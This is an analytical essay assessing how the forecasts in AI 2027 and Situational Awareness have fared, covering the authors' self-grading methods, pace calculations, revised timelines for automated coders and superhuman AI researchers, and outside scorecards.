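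American policy is unsettled. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want more open models from American developers. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that the United States will win by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and small businesses, with open weights to keep prices down. Microsoft would benefit from this because it rents out the computers that run such models. Neither the letter nor the chairs' proposal for American open models fits with treating advanced AI as a state secret.

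### Public attention

The AI Futures Project's scenario predicted a steep rise in public attention to AI, but the survey the group used to track public concern showed no increase. The group considers this its biggest error. It doubts that the survey was the right measure, though, because AI seems to its members much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

Their doubt is reasonable. A survey on the country's single most important problem, for example, would miss people who used to rank AI tenth and now rank it third. But they chose the measure before they knew the result, and replacing it afterwards would let them pick one that supports their prediction, so it should still count as a miss. If they think another survey is better, they can name it now and use it for 2027.

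The scenario's other claims about the public mood are too vague to score. In the scenario, by late 2026 most people have stopped expecting the hype to blow over and accept AI as the next big thing, though they disagree about how big. That could describe almost any year since ChatGPT came out. A more specific prediction is that AI will rise from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities in February 2027. No administration publishes such a list, so graders would have to infer the ranking from what officials do.

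The prediction of a 10,000-person protest is much easier to judge. The protest has to take place in Washington, with AI as its main target and a credible crowd estimate close to 10,000. A march about unemployment where some people carried signs about AI would not count. The prediction is for late 2026, so it stays open until 31 December.

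## How the AI 2027 authors scored themselves

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions in *AI 2027* twice, in February and August 2026. It also chose how to measure the predictions and how to combine the results. It had to guess one important result, how much AI speeds up a company's research, because nobody can observe this directly. However, it published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome, and it did not score itself especially generously.

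### The method

The AI Futures Project describes its method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are roughly on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Speed up or slow down the forecast to match.

The third step works only if events follow the scenario's path, even if at a different speed. A revenue forecast can be 80% met, but a forecast that China will merge its AI projects by mid-2026 either comes true or doesn't. The authors grade these yes-or-no forecasts separately, in words, and their method has no rule for how many misses would show that events have left the scenario's path.

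Even for numerical predictions, there is more than one way to calculate a pace. One is to divide the predicted time by the actual time. *AI 2027* expected the leading company's valuation to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in a little under three months, and OpenAI took more than six, which gives roughly the authors' score of 0.44x. Another is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace was 0.19x. The first method gives a pace below 0.33x for the same prediction, because the rise should have taken about three months and the best score was still only 81% after nine, at the end of 2025.

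### The February grading

The February grading covered predictions for 2025, using data up to the end of that year, and put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives the results by category. The benchmark figure is the gain calculated above, and the revenue figure is derived from the category's average and its valuation score.

| Category | Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Detail |
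|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | About 0.19x | 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, against a predicted 85% |
| Coding time horizon | 1.04x or 0.66x | The higher figure uses the intended curve, the lower one the misdrawn graph |
| Revenue and valuation | 0.80x | About 1.16x for revenue and 0.44x for valuation |
| Research uplift | 0.17x | Based on the authors' own estimates |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace | The largest training run was a possible exception |

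The results behind the single figure of 65% varied widely. Money and chips arrived roughly when AI 2027 predicted, but coding benchmark scores and the help AI gave to researchers were far behind.

The authors judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims about 2025 to be on schedule. These grades are less rigorous than the numerical ones because they aren't based on a scale, and some of the claims were nearly certain to be right. For example, the scenario describes how companies train a model to follow a written specification. That description was already true when the scenario was published, and the authors admit that it was an easy prediction.

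Other grades are open to dispute. The authors counted AI's usefulness for making biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader objected that both companies had acted partly as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Another reader asked how claims about Agent-1, the model OpenBrain develops in late 2025, could be mostly correct when the group's graph seemed to give Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best public models at the end of 2025, had a horizon of under five hours even at a 50% success rate. The scenario could still be right about how companies would train a model like Agent-1 and how it would behave, but "on pace" does not mean that a model that capable existed.

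The authors recorded some misses. They estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, much shorter than OpenBrain's lead in the scenario. A reader pointed out a miss they had left out. The reader had understood from *AI 2027* that OpenBrain would keep Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, and noted that real companies were releasing their best coding agents after about one month. An author agreed and wrote that he had forgotten to mention it.

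### How averaging changes the score

The February grading used 15 predictions, 7 of them about computing power. The authors combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on whether they used means or medians. Their headline figure of 65% is near the top of that range. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

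The median of the 15 predictions was 84% of the expected pace, so at least eight reached that pace or better. The mean is lower because a few predictions did very badly. Averaging by category gives those few more weight. For example, if seven predictions about computing power all score 1x and one about uplift scores 0.17x, the mean of the eight predictions is 0.90x, but the mean of the two category averages is 0.59x.

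The authors prefer to score by category because they don't want predictions about chips to dominate the result. Most of their uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive concerns how much ability a given amount of computing power buys, and they can track ability directly. That is a good reason if the aim is to forecast dates. Scoring by category is also a fairer way to judge the authors' skill, because the seven predictions about computing power are not independent. If companies buy chips at about the expected rate, most of them come true together.

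The authors' choice of rule lowered their score by 10 to 20 points, so they probably didn't pick it to look good. The choice of curve for the time horizon matters almost as much. If the table's five categories count equally, using 0.66x instead of 1.04x lowers the average by nearly 8 points.

Choosing which forecast to grade time horizons against could become a bigger problem in the next grading. The authors wrote in February that a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, set to the pace of *AI 2027*, reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026. A comparable trajectory in their newer model reaches about a year. A commenter asked which of the two was the prediction. The same measurement could be close to schedule under the older model and far behind under the newer one, which the authors built after much of the evidence was in.

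### The August regrading

In a note added to the February post, the AI Futures Project reported that preliminary data up to July 2026 pointed to a pace of about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the full regrading on 16 August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them, and used 75% to calculate dates. That figure matches February's mean over individual predictions only by coincidence, since the February mean came from a different set of predictions and a rule the authors had rejected.

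The set of predictions changed in three ways:

- The authors dropped their predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for computing power in late 2025, because these were old.
- They did not grade the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data on its real counterpart.
- They split uplift in two, with separate estimates for the models a company has released and those it uses internally. In February they had compared one estimate with both of the scenario's figures.

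Dropping the benchmarks almost certainly raised the overall score, because they were among the worst misses. If the five categories in the February table counted equally and averaged 65%, removing one that scored 19% would raise the average of the rest to about 77%, even if nothing had changed in the world. The true weights may be different, but removing a below-average category would still raise the average.

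The effect of dropping the computing predictions is harder to guess. Most were on pace, so removing them would tend to lower the average, but removing the poor result for the largest training run would raise it. Nobody can tell how a grade for DeepCent would have changed the average. Splitting uplift looks like a clear improvement, since a company's internal models can be well ahead of its public ones. Uplift still scored much lower than the other categories after the split.

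Dropping old predictions is defensible because the authors need to know how fast AI is moving now for their forecasts, and a benchmark score from mid-2025 is little help in estimating its speed a year later. But a record of how well *AI 2027* predicted events should include every prediction that came due. Unless someone grades the same predictions at both dates, the rise from 65% to 75% is weak evidence that events were catching up with the scenario.

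Some of the rise was real. Lifland noted in the spring that valuations, which had scored 0.44x in February, were about on trend and that revenue had moved further ahead. Raising valuation to 1x and leaving revenue unchanged would lift their shared category from 0.80x to 1.08x, adding almost 6 points to an average of five equally weighted categories.

Public attention lowered the average, because the survey measure the authors used had not risen. If five categories average 90% and a sixth scores zero, the overall average is 75%. Kokotajlo has since granted that they perhaps should have left public attention out of a calculation about timing, because the speed of AI progress does not depend on whether the public notices. A grade for the scenario as a whole should still include it.

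### Stretching the calendar

The method's last step converts the pace of progress into new dates. The scenario came out in early April 2025, and its AI becomes a superhuman coder 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, 23 months of predicted progress takes 35.4 months (23 ÷ 0.65), which moves the event to March 2028. At 75%, it takes 30.7 months, which moves the event to late October 2027.

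These dates are later than the ones the authors gave, because the authors used an earlier end point. Lifland and colleagues used this formula in August, with dates written as decimal years:

new date = (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 + 2025.25

The result is 2027.58, or about the start of August 2027. The formula uses the start of 2027 as the scenario's date, not March. The authors were estimating the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They consider that a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder, so an earlier date is defensible, but stretching the timeline turns the two-month difference into about three months.

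| Pace | Event at the start of 2027 | Event in March 2027 | Authors' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60x | March 2028 | June 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 0.65x | December 2027 | March 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 0.75x | August 2027 | October 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 0.90x | March 2027 | May 2027 | None given |

The authors' "late 2027" comes from the February grading, which stretched the whole takeoff, the period in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The takeoff lasts 12 months in the scenario, all of 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it lasts 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

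A constant pace is a weak assumption for that period because AI would be speeding up its own development. If slow progress delays the first fully automated coder by a year, that coder may still improve the next model as quickly as it would have a year earlier. The takeoff would then start a year late but still last 12 months. Stretching the timeline instead slows every later step by the same proportion, including steps that had not begun when the authors measured the pace.

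After their February calculation, the authors used their forecasting model to account for slower expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo thought at the time that a takeoff was more likely to last about one year than two. In August he gave the stretched date so little weight that it moved his forecast for an Automated Coder by only one month.

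If both gradings are right, the pace increased. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months from April to December 2025 covered just under six months of the scenario. At 75%, the 16 months to the end of July 2026 covered 12. The first seven months of 2026 therefore covered about six months of the scenario, a pace of 0.88x. At that rate, the scenario's remaining 11 months, to March 2027, would take 12.5 months and end in mid-August 2027, more than two months earlier than at a constant 75%. Part of the increase comes from the two gradings covering different sets of predictions, so 0.88x may be too high.

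### The dispute over 17%

How much the pace changes in future depends mostly on research uplift, which had the lowest score in February. In the spring of 2026, Steve Newman argued that this low score made the headline figure of 65% misleading. He considered uplift the most important part of the forecast because the scenario's fast takeoff depends on it. He wrote that the 65% mainly reflected measures with no direct connection to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data center construction. By his reading, the authors had found only 17% of the uplift they predicted.

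Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% figure measured the pace of change, not the amount of uplift. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and they later decided that uplift at their starting point, April 2025, had been lower than they thought. Their estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for April. Kokotajlo compared this to a line on a graph that has about the expected slope but sits lower than expected.

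Invented numbers show how a lower starting point can produce such a score. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.12 to 1.30 over the period, and the authors now think it rose from 1.00 to 1.15:

| Calculation | Start | End | Gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.12 | 1.30 | 0.18 | 1x |
| Actual end, original start | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.03 | 0.17x |
| Actual end, revised start | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.83x |

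The two lower rows have the same outcome at the end of the period and differ only in the belief about April 2025, which changes the pace fivefold. The AI Futures Project commented under its grading that the low score was "arguably" unfair to the scenario for this reason. If uplift had scored 1x, the average of the five equally weighted categories would have been about 82% instead of 65%.

The reply shows that uplift had not grown at one sixth of the predicted speed, at least on the authors' own estimates, and Newman corrected his essay. He was also only partly right about what kept the headline figure high. Computing power raised the average, but the coding benchmark lowered it.

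His larger point still holds, because the takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on how much AI is helping as well as how fast that help is growing. If uplift at the end of 2025 was at the level *AI 2027* originally predicted for April, the leading company was about nine months behind. If uplift then grew at the predicted rate, the company would reach every later level nine months late, and an event due in March 2027 would happen in December. That is a serious delay, but it would stay the same length, whereas the delay would keep growing if the whole schedule were stretched.

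The claim about the slope also needs more support. Lifland acknowledged that uplift, unlike the other measures, is an educated guess, and its starting and end points are based on different kinds of evidence. The authors lowered the starting point after METR's randomized trial of open-source developers. For the end of 2025, the February grading cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speedup of 2x. The authors discounted that figure heavily, but METR's trial had already shown how unreliable such self-reports can be. If the starting point is based on timed work and the end point even partly on self-reports, the slope will look steeper than it was.

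The reply also doesn't address how much weight uplift should get. The authors count it as one category among several, which is reasonable for an overall grade, but someone who wants to know whether an intelligence explosion is coming might reasonably give it half the total. With five categories averaging 65%, the four besides uplift average 77%, and giving uplift half the weight lowers the score to 47%. Using the invented example's 0.83x for uplift instead gives 80%. For that reader, the unresolved question about the starting point matters more than any choice about averaging.

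By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration, or uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, the same category had received its worst score. Either uplift rose extraordinarily fast in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

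## How the authors' expected dates have moved

*AI 2027* has also revised its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Its dates moved later during 2025, partly because its authors came to think they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers. The dates then moved earlier three times, in April, August and November 2026.

The forecasts concern three milestones, which the authors expect in this order:

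| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| AGI, or "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

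Confusing the milestones can make a forecaster seem to have changed his mind when he hasn't. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than an Automated Coder, was 2030. He added a year to get his median for AGI, 2031.

### Later dates during 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects Kokotajlo's and Lifland's statements since 2018. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022, and stayed at 2027 until January 2025. The oldest figures are inferred from probabilities he gave for related questions. Some of his statements are about events other than AGI, such as a "point of no return" or the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

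| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If "2028" means the middle of that year, as in the authors' graph, Kokotajlo's median moved about 29 months later in the nine months after publication, or more than three months for each month that passed. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years.

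Kokotajlo first moved his expected date, from 2027 to 2028, two months before publication. He credited an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He suspected that slower gains from training ever-larger models had also shaped his intuitions.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. He moved it again in November after seeing early results from a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced that model in December. The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's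 investigation of Anthropic challenged that assumption a year later.

The authors adjust the model's dates using their own judgment. In January 2026, Lifland's date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his date for AGI was a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out the speedup from AI automating hardware research and the wider economy. A new date from either author can therefore reflect new evidence, a change to the model or a change in personal judgment.

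### The dispute over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Critics such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's claims, saw this as a retreat. The authors answered that 2027 had been the single most likely year in their forecasts, and that their median estimates had been later from the start.

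Alexander gave the medians on launch day, which supports the authors' account and shows they had not promised AGI in 2027. But the critics were right that the forecasts had moved a long way in one direction. The median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, which is a substantial revision regardless of the mode.

The authors are also partly to blame for the confusion, because for seven months the title included 2027 but readers had to look beyond the front page to find the medians.

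The year in *AI 2027* started as one author's median forecast and became a mode while the project was under way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but almost everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They made few changes because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting.

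Press coverage then made the revision look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project objected to articles in outlets including *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mirror*, and listed three kinds of error:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date.
- Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output.
- Some attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's settings by default and said so.

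The second error adds a year to Kokotajlo's revision. His January 2026 median is about three and a half years after the middle of 2027, but two and a half years after his real starting point in 2028. For Lifland, the same error turns a change of three and a half years into one of seven and a half. Attributing Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo combines the two mistakes. The authors conceded that the comparison was "tricky" because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode.

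### Earlier dates in April 2026

The authors switched their main attention to the Automated Coder in 2026. Their medians for it moved earlier twice before METR's investigation came out:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None yet |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None yet |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

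In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. METR had introduced a new set of tasks, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. With Kokotajlo's new estimate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55.

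In the April revision, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The authors also saw support outside the tests. Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies kept predicting that automated research would come soon, although the authors gave these predictions little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

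Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to around mid-2029 and Lifland's to around mid-2033. Both forecasts had moved later since publication, and this change reversed well over half of that delay for Kokotajlo and a little less than half for Lifland.

### The three-number model of August 2026

By their August update, Lifland and colleagues had become less happy with forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

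The simple version of their method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- AI currently makes these engineers 2 times as fast.
- The gain over normal speed, which is uplift minus one, doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x.

The model subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

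number of doublings = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. The next table changes one of the three numbers at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Time needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
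| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The authors discuss all of the alternative figures. The 4x and the 3.5-month doubling time come from Anthropic's staff surveys. The 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, comes from METR's second trial. In the group's full model, the threshold is 32x in the median case, but the authors expected the true figure to be a little lower.

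The threshold affects the date least, since raising it by more than half adds only four months. Current uplift affects the date most, and estimates of it also differ the most. Replacing METR's trial result with the survey answer moves the date by more than two and a half years.

Kokotajlo's August median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's date. The full model lets AI speed up its own development, so the doubling time shrinks as that speedup grows. He also subtracted one month because *AI 2027*'s schedule, stretched to match the measured pace, gave an earlier date.

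The AI Futures Project's authors found it encouraging that three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. For example, Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth in the revenue method. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output when he set his uplift figures.

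Their ranges were still very wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Lifland stretched his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same in April 2025, when the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

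The August update also made all the forecasts assume that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Until then, the authors had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had assumed no slowdown while the supporting documents implied the opposite. After the change, an author who had allowed for regulation could move to an earlier date without any new evidence about AI.

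### The November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If the highest estimate is Kokotajlo's, his median for AGI is back in 2027, where it was when the group started writing the scenario.

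Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modeling might contain errors but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

They used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
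|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
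| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI does not speed up research any further, but the faster pace of the past year is enough to give a date in 2027. 凤凰网 reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since.

The full model gives the earliest date, but that date also has the least secure basis. The authors run the model many times with different assumptions, then keep only the runs in which AI is speeding up overall progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, the speedup they inferred from METR's report. In August the model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance, so few runs would have reached it. The February date therefore comes from a small set of extreme runs in a model that had just failed to predict the speedup.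 When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later, because the typical remaining run had been accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x over those months.

A surprise this large can mean that the forecast was wrong, that the new measurement is wrong, or some of each. An invented example shows how much depends on the measurement. Suppose there was a 4% chance of a speedup this large, and METR would report one 70% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After reading the report, the chance that the speedup is real would be only 23%:

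(0.04 × 0.70) ÷ (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 0.23

The speedup would be more likely than not only if METR's chance of a false alarm were below about 3%. The authors probably started above the example's 4%, because they never fully trusted their model and other evidence had arrived since August, including staff reports of a 12x speedup. But the example shows why they needed a great deal of confidence in METR's estimate to move as far as they did.

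Outsiders will find it hard to share that confidence, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. If the low end of METR's range is right, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, roughly what one version of the authors' model had assumed for May. Most of the reason for the November revision would then disappear.

The authors had evidence besides METR's report, and some of their other methods do not need its estimate of AI's share. But those methods offer limited independent support because the staff surveys and automation figures also come from Anthropic. Cotra reached a similar conclusion, that simply extending the acceleration leads to superintelligence within about a year, but she worked from the same public report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft.

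Some sympathetic readers were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought most of the revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who ignored the companies, but it was reasonable to wait for an outside check because the companies have an interest in seeming fast.

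The authors could not settle on an explanation for their model's failure. It is too early to judge their forecast for 2027, and it will go untested if a company or government slows AI development enough to affect the outcome.

### Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei

Aschenbrenner's best-known dates are still those in *Situational Awareness*, which predicts AGI by the end of 2027. His fund's performance is a poor measure of whether his predictions are on schedule, because share prices depend on what other investors already expect. A fund can make money on chip and power companies while AI research falls behind his schedule, or lose money while research runs ahead of it. Its holdings also don't show how likely he thinks any date is.

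In its November update, the AI Futures Project returned to roughly his position. His definition of AGI is easier to meet than that of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because an AI could do a researcher's job without being better than the best people. He will therefore be right about 2027 if the authors are.

Altman gave more specific dates in October 2025 than in any of his three essays. He said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail completely. These are goals rather than predictions, and "intern" is a vague standard. But the second goal is close enough to a Superhuman AI Researcher to compare the two, and by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier than OpenAI's March 2028 target.

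OpenAI has also begun to speak of AGI in the present tense. Axios reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the message "Welcome to the AGI era". Astra fits Altman's loose description of AGI from early 2025 but not the AI Futures Project's definition, since it still did worse than people at tasks that depend on judgment.

Amodei's dates have moved later gradually, and his wording makes this easy to miss:

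| Date of essay | Wording about powerful AI | Earliest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "As early as 2026" | January 2026 |
| April 2025 | "As soon as 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 |
| January 2026 | "As little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 |

The earliest possible date moved a year later over 15 months. None of these statements can be proved wrong, because none gives a latest date, whereas Anthropic's official prediction does. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had defined its terms more precisely and predicted some intermediate steps.

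Amodei's January essay was more cautious about the date than his first one, but by September he was more worried about the pace. Brinsa reports that his first concern was AI's growing role in developing its own successors, and that he urged AI companies to slow down. Anthropic could gain if competitors listened, so the appeal involves some self-interest. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a belief that powerful AI is many years away.

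## Outside scorecards and how to count a partial hit

Outside readers began grading the essays within months, mostly on forums and personal websites. They used much the same public evidence but reached very different totals. In May 2026, one grader judged half of the *Situational Awareness* predictions he checked to be false. About three weeks later, another marked only one in eight as wrong.

Nathan Delisle published a numerical audit of *Situational Awareness* in June 2025. He calculated where Aschenbrenner's growth rates would put each measure by then and compared the results with public data. Investment, chip production and electricity use were on schedule, but the largest training clusters and AI revenue were behind. He also found rough support for the predicted gains from better algorithms, although his range of 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year is wide enough to include a rate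 less than half of Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

The following March, Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) scored the whole essay theme by theme. In May, Dubach's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) counted individual predictions. In June, a forum user called Edison published *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades eight major claims.

Graders could start on *AI 2027* sooner because its first chapter is set in mid-2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) compared that chapter's two numerical forecasts with the best scores in July. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) made the same comparison in early October and reached nearly the opposite verdict. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 claims from the whole scenario.

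| Scorecard | Date | Claims graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle | June 2025 | Growth rates in *Situational Awareness* | Mostly on schedule; largest cluster and revenue behind |
| Harris | March 2026 | Themes in *Situational Awareness* | Investment ahead; benchmarks about as expected; government response and revenue behind |
| Dubach | May 2026 | 16 in *Situational Awareness* | 8 confirmed, 8 falsified |
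| Edison | June 2026 | 8 in *Situational Awareness* | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early to grade |
| *Agents lag* | July 2025 | 2 in *AI 2027* | Both behind, at perhaps half speed |
| *Checking in* | October 2025 | Claims about mid-2025 in *AI 2027* | Late by "weeks, not months" |
| *AI 2027 Tracker* | April 2026 | 53 in *AI 2027* | 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging, 9 not yet testable |

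### Choosing and splitting the claims

A scorecard can report high accuracy by grading easy claims. A tracker released in May 2025, a month after *AI 2027*, reported 100% accuracy. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* objected that the claims the tracker had resolved were obvious, very general or already true at publication, such as the claim that the better AI agents are expensive. Grading only numerical forecasts avoids this problem, but it left only two forecasts to grade.

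Dubach counts eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions as confirmed, but Aschenbrenner hardly made some of them. In one case, Aschenbrenner had cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD that the AI chip market would reach $400 billion in 2027. Dubach counts this as confirmed because AMD reaffirmed it and then forecast $1 trillion by 2030, but a company's new forecast can't confirm its old one. Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with predicting the US decision to sell advanced chips to the Gulf states, which Aschenbrenner had mentioned only as something to avoid.

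Three of the eight political failures Dubach counted are parts of the government project that Aschenbrenner expects by 2027/28: a voluntary merger of the labs, trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. Edison treated the project as one claim and left it open because the deadline had not passed. By Edison's method, Dubach would have counted at most five political failures, and the export controls of November 2026 have since put another in doubt. Dubach dropped the count in an August revision and called the political verdict provisional.

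Some passages combine several claims. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) quotes a prediction that by about 2025/26 AI will bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year, beat PhDs at raw problem-solving and produce companies worth $10 trillion. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 support the problem-solving claim. Whether the revenue claim is correct depends on whose sales count. Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May, about half of the predicted value. A grader who treats the passage as one claim will probably record a miss, but grading each claim separately gives a hit, a disputed result and a probable miss.

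Edison's only "wrong" grade also went to a compound claim, that open-weight models would fade and that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead. A commenter objected that open models were still well behind the best closed ones. Edison defended the grade on open models fading but conceded that the question of a lasting lead was less settled. Edison had also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict. Few graders set such a condition in advance, and doing so makes a grade much harder to adjust later.

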